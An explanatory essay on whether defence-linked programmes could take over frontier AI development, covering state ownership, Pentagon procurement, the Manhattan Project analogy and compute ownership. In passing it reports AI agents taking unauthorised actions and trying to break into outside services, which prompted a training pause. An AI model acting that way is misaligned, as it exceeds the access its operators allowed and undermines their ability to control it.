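# Whether defence-linked AI programmes could drive frontier AI, and how that could lead to catastrophe

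## What counts as a defence-linked AI programme, and what it means to drive the frontier

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and in late 2026 mostly private companies train them. Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe expect a government or defence-linked project to take over that work and run it with weaker safeguards. Others argue that commercial laboratories will keep driving the technology while armed forces adapt what those laboratories make. A third group thinks defence agencies can change frontier AI through purchasing and legal pressure, without building any of it.

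A defence-linked AI programme is one that a military, intelligence or national-security body funds, directs, owns or runs. This includes both a university grant and a secret data centre. Driving the frontier means deciding when the next most capable models go into training, how large they are and what they are for. Many defence-linked programmes don't drive the frontier in this sense, because of how developers make models.

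### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier training run needs many thousands of advanced chips, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end very badly by default. The developer also gathers an enormous body of text, code and images. During pre-training on this data, software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model.

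Pre-training usually takes more computing than any other stage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the research by an international panel, projected that computing for some models would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in a 2024 interview reported by The Decoder that pre-training alone can last months. People in the field measure a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. That is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that speed they reach in practice, times the seconds they run. Thirty thousand chips rated at 10^15 operations a second, working at 40 per cent of that speed for a hundred days, would perform about 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set the same figure as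 the threshold above which companies had to report to the government.

Initial training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably respond in useful or appropriate ways. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of chosen data, to make it an assistant, a programmer or an intelligence analyst, and to teach it to refuse certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, and that reliable testing before release has become harder. After testing, the developer decides who may use the model and monitors how they use it.

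Different people could in principle make these decisions, and at different times. Whoever commits the chips and money decides the size and timing of a training run, mostly before it begins. The model's purpose depends somewhat on the data and a great deal on fine-tuning. Safeguards (safety training, testing, usage limits, monitoring, security, the power to stop) can be added at almost every stage, including the middle of a run. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, noted that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, while Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. Someone must also decide how widely to release the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies, and later offered Fable 5 to the public with measures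 that block answers in certain high-risk areas, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

A practical test of who drives the frontier is who can halt a training run, and at two leading laboratories the company made that decision. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. It was the second leading laboratory to disclose such a pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

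### A ladder of state involvement

A state can be involved in AI in six ways: it can fund research, buy products, test them, compel companies, own shares in them, or build models itself. These are ordered roughly from least to most influence over training, but an official with legal powers may have far more influence than a minority shareholder.

Funding is the oldest relation between defence programmes and AI development. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* counted 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. It found a small handful with military connections, most of them doing basic research, and no large government or military project. It concluded that governments might matter mainly as regulators of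 private work rather than as drivers of it. The survey used only public information, so it would have missed any secret project, and it predates the current generation of models. Still, it is a good example of defence money supporting work in the field without defence agencies directing the field.

As a customer, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025) runs commercial models on its networks, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with eight companies for classified use (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that he wants several suppliers because the leading one changes from month to month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic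 by October*). The department is therefore hedging against changes in the lead that it cannot predict, rather than deciding which company leads.

Testing an AI product before military use does not by itself give the tester control over its development. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security tests before the Pentagon approved OpenAI's product for unclassified work. Those tests determined whether service members could use a finished product on their own systems, and OpenAI needed no one's approval to train it. A testing body that could block a training run or a public release would count among the authorities that compel.

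A state with no AI researchers of its own might still influence training by compelling a company to change its model. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing private industry, against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes three things the government might demand under the Act. It could demand priority access to an existing product, which is well-established law. It could demand the same model without the contract terms that forbid some uses, which is contested. Or it could order the company to retrain the model to remove its refusals, the only one of the three that would change the model's weights. That looks much more like demanding a new product and has weaker legal support. Hastings-Woodhouse raises the more drastic possibility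 that the president could use the Act to direct so much of the country's computing to a government project that nobody else could carry out a frontier training run. The state would then have something close to nationalisation without buying any shares. Whether the courts or Congress would allow that is in dispute.

Government ownership gets more attention but may give less control. The US government holds about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a think tank's count of 41 companies in which it has taken stakes during President Trump's second term. Stakes in the AI laboratories were only under discussion in mid-2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that Trump spoke of making the public partners in AI companies. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies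 to give the US government*, relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of a 5 per cent stake for a public fund. A stake of that size would pay dividends and perhaps make a company listen to the government, but it would not let the government schedule training runs. *Soft Nationalization* analyses how Washington might gain control of AI companies step by step through contracts, rules and security demands. One of its writers commented that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that the government probably wants only some kinds of control.

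A state that builds frontier AI would run the training itself. Barnett and Scher list three ways the US could begin a national project, meaning a single state-directed effort to build frontier AI: the government could nationalise existing developers, start its own project, or enter a public-private partnership. The United States has no such project at the frontier. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, builds AI on the national laboratories' supercomputers, but as a platform for scientific discovery.

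Some arrangements fall between buying a model and building one. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan in which a company would further train a copy of its model on secret material, such as surveillance reports, in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. This goes beyond buying because it changes the model's weights for a military purpose. It is still far from building, since the company has already done the expensive initial training for commercial reasons and on a schedule the Pentagon did not set. That gap will narrow if a growing share of a model's ability comes from later-stage training, as the 2026 safety report suggests.

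The Pentagon is therefore involved in AI as a customer but not as a builder of frontier models, and people easily confuse the two roles. Official names add to the confusion. The office that deploys AI across the Pentagon is now called the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order in September 2026 told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A reader who saw only the office's name would reasonably picture a laboratory. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new term marks no technical milestone, and the office says its existing programmes continue as before.

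Careful writers also seem to disagree when they are discussing different questions. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology (one that spreads through the whole economy and is not built for one use). Every tank depends on electricity, but the state is only a customer for it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the government is never just one buyer among others in national-security AI. Both can be right, because a state may dictate terms for everything that runs on its classified networks without influencing the size of next year's largest model.

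### The catastrophe argument in four claims

The worry about defence-led AI is an argument with four parts:

1. A defence-linked programme comes to direct the training of frontier models.
2. That programme reaches or passes the commercial frontier.
3. Its safeguards are weaker than they would otherwise have been.
4. The weaker safeguards lead to a catastrophe.

Each claim depends on those above it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each step a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps held, would give the whole sequence about a 6 per cent chance. That figure excludes the danger from commercial AI, since a company can cause a catastrophe without military help. The difficulty of the steps also depends on how a project begins. A government that absorbed the leading laboratories would reach the frontier immediately, while one that started from scratch would need chips, staff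 and time to catch up.

The claim about safeguards holds only if a state project would be more dangerous than what would have happened without it. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a US national project, rate both it and lightly regulated commercial development "high" for loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' intentions and that nobody can correct or stop. They rate the national project better on misuse but worse on war and lasting authoritarian rule. These are coarse judgements on a three-step scale, but Barnett and Scher have every reason to stress the dangers of a state race, and they find the extra danger mostly in geopolitics. A national project can also strengthen some safeguards while weakening others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a national project might be the most secure kind, because of strict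 rules on personnel, buildings and networks, while concentrating power to an alarming degree.

Those who expect a state takeover and fear it accept all four claims, but people can expect a takeover without fearing it. *IV. The Project*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that leading scientists, executives and officials will gradually agree that AGI is close, much as physicists came to agree that a bomb was possible, and that the state will then step in. This prediction supports the claims about direction and about reaching the frontier, but leaves open whether safeguards would weaken.

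People who expect commercial laboratories to stay in front reject the claim that a defence-linked programme will direct frontier training, and the rest of the argument depends on that claim. They can still agree that weak safeguards might end in disaster, but they would look for the weakness in companies. GCRI raised this concern in its survey, in relation to firms putting profit ahead of safety.

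The third position is that defence agencies act through purchases and legal pressure. It does not depend on the claims about direction or about reaching the frontier. It includes a modified version of the claim about safeguards, in which a company weakens the safeguards on its commercial model because it gives in to a powerful customer. People who hold this position can disagree about whether that would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

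### Military use is a separate worry

Autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command are often discussed alongside frontier development, but they are military uses of AI, and neither requires a military to train a frontier model. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was over how an existing model could be used. Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and control, is also a Palantir product, and the Pentagon could replace the commercial models inside it within months.

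An army could do terrible harm with a model two years behind the best, or with a narrow image-recognition program that no one would call frontier AI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that AI in weapons and command systems must be trustworthy and secure, and that current AI is neither. The essay also opposes a state race to AGI, but that problem needs a different remedy. A model that misreads a missile warning is dangerous because of what officers have connected it to. A rule against connecting it would address that danger even if frontier AI kept advancing at full speed, but it would not stop a government project from training a system its own staff could not control.

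The line between use and development blurs in one case, fine-tuning, because a developer can train a limit on use into the model as well as write it into a contract. A customer who objects to the limit then also objects to the training. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, one of the majority's reasons was that the company was able and willing to enforce its restrictions "through model training", so a defence system built on its model might fail to act when ordered. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

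## The case that national-security projects will take over frontier development

In "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will end up in charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He offers this mainly as a forecast. He also thinks government control would be better than the alternatives, but the forecast could be right even if that judgement is wrong.

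### Why Aschenbrenner expects the state to step in

Aschenbrenner expects governments to respond to AI as the United States responded to Covid in the spring of 2020. In early March few American officials took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. He concludes that governments ignore exponential growth until it frightens them, then act late, crudely and on an enormous scale. He expects a consensus on AGI to form as each new generation of models does something officials can see for themselves, such as automating much of software engineering.

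On one view, AI's economic importance alone would not bring in the security services. That would take a frightening demonstration, perhaps a model that helps novices make a biological weapon or one that hacks critical systems by itself. Officials would then see that superintelligence could make the existing US arsenal obsolete within years, and that a lead of a few months might decide a war. They would refuse to leave superintelligence under a company chief executive's command, just as they would with nuclear weapons.

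Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could keep its secrets from a full effort by Chinese intelligence, because the defence would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centres. He thinks the need for this security is almost enough on its own to require a government project, and that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories is a likely trigger for one.

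Aschenbrenner argues that regulation wouldn't be enough because the decisions will come too fast. He imagines a developer with ambiguous safety measurements considering a three-month delay to its next training run, just as intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Whoever makes that decision directs frontier development, and he wants that person to be in a chain of command that answers to elected officials. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would handle it competently.

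### The Commission and the Gladstone interviews

In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the idea gained some official standing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its annual report for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race towards advanced AI and acquire it (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*), but Congress did not set one up.

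*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how such a project could succeed or fail. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent twelve months interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former state hackers, constitutional lawyers, data-centre builders and staff at the leading laboratories. They also toured data centres with former special forces soldiers to assess their physical security.

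The Harrises' main finding is that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. In an earlier investigation, insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and that executives at some laboratories shut down employees' calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on everything it did. The Harrises add that US agencies cannot constitutionally spy on American companies but China is free to, so Beijing may at times know more than Washington about a laboratory's latest work.

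They wrote that most laboratory executives underestimate espionage, but they also printed an objection from a former OpenAI researcher. He guessed that OpenAI's leaders understand the risk and accept it, because bad security would bring them only a light penalty, while falling behind would lose them the race. If he is right, the case for state intervention gets stronger, since a government briefing can inform executives about the risk but won't change that incentive.

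Interviews like these can reveal particular weaknesses, but they are a poor way to measure how common those weaknesses are. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, and parts of the published text are redacted. Harris and Harris cite public cases in which a former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, but these cases support a narrower claim. Harris and Harris also accept that most laboratories improved their security somewhat after the earlier investigation. Their report builds on Aschenbrenner's essay, so it is only partly independent support for that essay.

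The Harrises found that American data centres depend on Chinese-made components and that most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which complicates the case for a takeover. A national project that used the same suppliers could install sabotaged or bugged hardware in its own buildings, and moving production home would take years. The Harrises therefore recommend many security measures that the government could adopt without a national project. Their evidence makes a good case for much tighter security at the laboratories, but a weaker one for officials directing the training.

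### The forecast against the record of 2025 and 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He predicted that by then a core team of a few hundred researchers would have moved to a secure site, the leading laboratories would have merged more or less voluntarily, and Congress would be appropriating trillions for chips and power.

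The early steps have gone roughly as he expected. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, and calls for nationalisation followed, as Adam Thierer recounts in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That summer a group of House Democrats demanded explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' AI agents tried to break into outside services, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright was already calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons notes.

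The funding has not followed. A year into the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme for science, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and industry $2.5 billion, much of it as computing time and access to models. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* also reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Senate appropriators proposed at most about $468 million for Genesis-related work.

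The government has not claimed control of frontier development either. In November 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, the concern that Aschenbrenner thought would set off a government takeover. But the attorney general promised when announcing it that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

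A spy scandal that same month came close to the trigger Aschenbrenner described. US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at one of Nvidia's major customers, who had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned and got his job back eleven days later, after President Trump lobbied the board, while members of both parties pushed for investigations and stricter controls on chip exports. The president was also reportedly considering a government stake in Nvidia, though he had said publicly that the legal problems worried him, according to CBS News. The case didn't quite match Aschenbrenner's scenario, because Nvidia makes chips and doesn't train the leading models, and nobody reported stolen weights, but it did involve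 suspected espionage at the centre of the industry, and the first response was trade policy.

The delay would not surprise Aschenbrenner, who points out that Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, that the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, and that the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. His predicted window runs until 2028 and is only weeks old, so the delay does not refute him. But a theory in which the government does very little before suddenly launching a full-scale effort is consistent with almost any year of government inaction. The joint venture he predicted between the White House and the technology industry has also become less likely politically. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and incoming committee chairs who have promised to investigate ties between the two are unlikely to vote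 trillions for it.

### Taking over without a government laboratory

The government could take over frontier development without building a laboratory that can beat the companies. Aschenbrenner says the government project he describes need not look like literal nationalisation, with researchers on the military payroll. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin and suggests a joint venture of cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government. He notes that this would be unusually private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, because companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Such a project would start at the frontier because it would inherit the companies' staff, chips and model weights.

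The laboratories are also becoming easier for a state to take control of. They now control land, buildings, grid connections, gas turbines and huge stocks of chips. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blog post by jhallard, argues that this makes them resemble the heavy industries that Washington has redirected before, as it did with medical supplies during Covid. The post notes that the government usually redirects industries by making the work profitable rather than by seizing anything. Researchers are harder to redirect than equipment, and if a few hundred key people resigned, a merged laboratory would have the machines without much of the knowledge needed to use them. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to join out of duty, as physicists joined the Manhattan Project, but those physicists were recruited during a war against Nazi Germany.

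Buying the companies outright would give the government the clearest control, but it is the least likely route. Some frontier laboratories belong to technology groups worth trillions of dollars that use the laboratories' models throughout their business, so the government would have to buy the whole group or break it up. A "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over certain major decisions, is cheaper. The Trump administration announced a golden-share deal with U.S. Steel in 2025. If a golden share in an AI company covered training runs, officials could stop a run while owning almost none of the company.

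Soft nationalisation stops short of full ownership. It can include minority stakes and golden shares, but most of its other tools don't involve shares. Officials could begin by making companies report their largest training runs. They could then station permanent staff in the laboratories, require security clearances for key researchers, require government approval for runs above a certain size, and eventually take seats on the boards. Most of these measures have precedents in nuclear regulation, drug approval or defence contracting. On this view, the US government adds controls as its fears grow and stops when it has what it needs, so a full takeover is a last resort.

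This is a more believable prediction than a sudden merger, but it leaves it less clear who would drive the frontier. Under a reporting rule, the company still makes every decision about training. If the state has the power to approve large runs, it can veto their timing and size. A state that also chose their purpose would be driving the frontier in the full sense. Some writers overlook these differences. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts as nationalisation, and so concludes that it has already begun. His examples include reports that India might take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam. That may be a real change in industrial policy, but it doesn't involve officials deciding what anyone trains. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns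 that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, as it does in Kalash's argument.

### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

When the US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942, the government was the only customer. No company sold atomic bombs or had a commercial reason to pay for the enormous plants needed to make them. The government could therefore take over the field without withdrawing any existing product from sale, and it could keep most of the knowledge secret because few people outside its programme were producing it.

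Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that the main AI developers, the intellectual property and the investment are all private, and that governments have already missed the chance to monopolise the technology. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that the main techniques have spread around the world since 2017, so trying to restrict access to them would probably fail and slow American work. They also reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that brings victory just by existing. In their view, a country gains from AI by using it well in thousands of places, which a secret military programme is bad at doing.

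Craig Martell and Matt Chessen's objection is worth taking seriously because neither is hostile to defence or to large government programmes. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and both want a national effort modelled on the Apollo programme, which was public and run by civilians. They estimate that Apollo took the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project, about 0.4 per cent a year, or $100 billion today. At that rate, the $7.5 billion or so committed to the Genesis Mission would cover about four weeks. Officials who talk of a new Manhattan Project also seem to mean something smaller. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the idea as bringing public and private talent together around AI infrastructure, with Wright linking it to a revival of nuclear power.

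Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are pushing AI policy off course, and her comparison of who holds the power is directly relevant to Aschenbrenner's "sane chain of command". She grants that the analogy usefully shows the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals, such as the heads of AI companies. But in the nuclear case that individual is the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have proposed limits. Copying the nuclear chain of command would move the power from several unelected people to one elected person, which is better in some respects and seriously risky in others. She also points out that nobody releases a nuclear weapon to the public, whereas much of the danger from AI comes after release, when people misuse a model on a large scale.

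Aschenbrenner answers the objection about the market by pointing to military technologies that later led to civilian industries. Private nuclear power flourished for a time after the government had built the bomb. Boeing developed the B-29 bomber, in a programme that cost more than the Manhattan Project, and later used its experience with military aircraft to build the 707 airliner. He expects the state to control the most dangerous AI systems through an unstable few years, after which companies would develop the civilian uses.

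The reply shows that state control and a commercial industry can coexist, but the Boeing example leaves out a cost. Airlines were not already flying B-29s when the air force ordered them, whereas AI companies sell the same general-purpose model to programmers and to the Pentagon. Congress would have to be strongly committed to reserving the best model for the state, because doing so would mean withdrawing a product from paying customers and replacing the revenue that helps fund the next model.

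Whether national-security projects take over frontier development depends mostly on how fast AI improves. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* notes that electricity never had a Manhattan Project, but electricity spread over decades. If AI also arrives as a long series of slightly better products, there may never be a moment when officials see it as a weapon comparable to the atomic bomb. If a lead of months really could decide a war, they would have reason to take over development, as Aschenbrenner predicts. They might act even if it couldn't, for example because they mistakenly believed that China had its own project. The scientists of the Manhattan Project feared a German bomb, although Germany had considered a crash programme and decided against it.

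### The nationalisation debate of 2026

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic early in 2026 brought nationalisation into public debate, after a period when it was discussed mostly in AI safety circles and classified settings, according to The Cairo Review. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told an industry audience in March that companies which took white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military were inviting nationalisation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reported both remarks. Karp's reasoning is cruder than Aschenbrenner's but perhaps more realistic about politics, because it depends only on the industry having many enemies and not on superintelligence.

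By June the argument had shifted from security to money. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half of each large AI company, to give the public a say in the technology and a share of the profits. The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan wrote in *Automatic for the people?* that senior officials were meanwhile talking to companies about handing over shares voluntarily, and that Trump had said he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. A later bill proposed transferring 50 per cent of certain companies' equity to a state fund, but a congressional report warned that it could face constitutional challenges (IANS, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026).

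None of this would necessarily create a defence-linked programme. A fund with half the shares could greatly change a company's training plans, but it would answer to whoever wrote its charter, and the sponsors had workers in mind. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would not necessarily create such a programme either. It would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to obtain a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and boards would have seats for a safety specialist, a union and the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework has not yet been introduced as a bill and does not define an AI company.

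The closest defence equivalent is in the Senate's defence bill for 2027, which would let a Pentagon office buy stakes in suppliers until 2037, but only in minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* objects that a Pentagon that owned part of one supplier would have a reason to turn down a better offer from a competitor. That problem would be worse in AI, where the department wants to be able to switch suppliers. Cato also counted 41 companies in the government's portfolio, but only 15 of the deals had closed and 22 had merely been announced.

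The state could also take over AI laboratories if they failed commercially. In August the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in The Guardian that the United States consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they proved commercially unviable. InternetUA reported that they consider the laboratories valuable to the public even if the business model fails. Nationalisation on these grounds would be closer to a bank rescue than to a Manhattan Project, and it could give the state control of frontier models without any official having decided that they were weapons.

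*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published at the end of October, is the most emphatic call for state control as a protection. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. He attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which, on his account, regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He also asks why anyone should trust an industry whose own researchers put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Aschenbrenner also compares AI to weapons of mass destruction and distrusts the companies that build it, but he wants the national security state involved because of its secrecy and its experience with dangerous weapons. Anyone who shares Ackerman's worry about concentrated power has reason to be nervous about those qualities,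 so it matters a great deal to them whether the new owner is a civilian regulator or the Pentagon.

Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both public stakes, which he calls "soft" nationalisation, and outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation. He argues that under either, officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He says that competition shows which ideas work, and that governments that replace it get stagnation. He would address worries about AI through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. That could answer Sanders's complaint about who gets the money, but Aschenbrenner is worried about theft, and a tax would not stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the model weights. General regulation could require better security. But if the Harrises are right about how exposed the laboratories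 are, they would need help from the intelligence agencies to meet that requirement, and Thierer would have to say how much access to the companies he would allow those agencies.

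## The case that militaries follow commercial laboratories

States have built little frontier AI so far, and anyone who expects them to take it over has to explain why. No defence ministry is known to have trained a model that led the field, and companies increased their lead in the same years that officials became most excited about AI. People who think militaries will keep following commercial laboratories cite this record and an economic argument for why it should continue.

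### Counting the projects

The earliest systematic evidence comes from two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum 2017) identified 45 projects aiming at AGI, most of them in universities or companies. The 2020 survey counted 72, after a wider search of conference proceedings, project websites, press articles, Crunchbase (a database of companies) and GitHub (where programmers publish code). The researchers counted a project as active if it had shown any visible sign of activity in the previous three years.

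The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) survey of 72 AGI projects defined military connections broadly. It counted any project that belonged to a military organisation, took military money or otherwise collaborated with a military, even if the money paid for basic research or work unrelated to AGI. Only nine projects qualified. Most were academic groups with grants from funders such as the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Two had ties beyond research grants. Cyc, a company project begun in 1984, worked on terrorism analysis for US defence agencies, and Soar, at the University of Michigan, had a spin-off company that advertised military applications. GCRI described this work as largely tactical and found no military pursuing AGI for a major strategic purpose.

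The count of nine projects with military ties is a minimum. The researchers confirmed that two others had none, but they couldn't tell for the remaining 61. Their search would also have missed any secret programme, and because it was mainly in English, it might have missed a public one described only in Chinese or Russian.

Because there were too many to count, they also left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, unless those projects said they were trying to build AGI. OpenAI and DeepMind did say so and were included, but neither was among the nine projects with identified military ties. Several of the nine were building "cognitive architectures", hand-designed models of how the parts of a mind fit together, and none of the nine went on to produce a leading language model. In this sample, then, defence money mostly supported research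 other than deep learning.

The same rule would be nearly useless today. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all took Pentagon contracts in 2025, so a new survey would count most of the leading American laboratories as having military connections, even though the same people still decide what to train. It would be more useful to ask whether any defence body drives frontier AI development, and nothing on the public record suggests that one does.

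### Who owns the computers

Private ownership of the computers used for training has grown quickly. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on about 500 machines that came into use between 2019 and early 2025. Companies owned less than 40 per cent of the total computing performance in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent, with the rest in mixed ownership.

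The performance of the best company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of the best public ones by a factor of 1.9. At those rates, if the two started level, the best company machine would have nearly six times the performance of the best public one after five years, since (2.7/1.9)^5 is about 5.8. The real gap in March 2025 was a little smaller. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. El Capitan is defence-linked, because Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. It cost about $600 million, while the hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion.

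These figures come from a sample that Pilz and colleagues estimate covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They think it covers governments better than companies, because governments publish more about their machines, so the private share may be even higher. Their method would miss a secret military machine, but one as powerful as Colossus would need something like 200,000 advanced chips and 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 American households use. Chip suppliers and grid operators would probably notice. Governments can also rent computing power from cloud companies, so a government that owns little may still have access to a lot.

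Governments did not lead AI research even when they owned the most powerful machine. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the dataset in 2019 and 2020, and another Oak Ridge machine, Frontier, led it in June 2022 and June 2023. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was ahead in language models even though the US government owned the most powerful AI supercomputer in the dataset. The national laboratories had built their machines for many kinds of science and would not have set one aside for months to train a chatbot. This supports the case that militaries follow commercial laboratories, but it also means that hardware wasn't the only thing holding the government back.

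Ownership of the models has changed in the same way. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that universities' share of large-scale models fell from about 65 per cent in 2012 to 10 per cent in 2023. According to Stanford University's AI Index, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023. The "notable" category covers much more than the frontier. Industry's share of frontier models is probably even higher, because their training runs are larger and cost more.

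Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Amazon's cloud business more than $100 billion. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in its 2025 budget, about 2% of Microsoft's figure. The comparison is rough, because much of the companies' spending goes to serving customers and the Pentagon's figure excludes secret programmes. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion, but that covered autonomous systems as well as AI, and most of it was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, which do not necessarily bring a military closer to training a frontier model.

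### How defence lost its lead

Defence agencies did once lead AI research. In 1961 the agency later called DARPA started a small programme in command and control, partly because the Air Force had an expensive spare computer and a contractor with too little work. The programme grew into the Information Processing Techniques Office, which funded much of the early AI research at American universities. AI then had hardly any commercial market, so the government's preferences strongly influenced what researchers studied.

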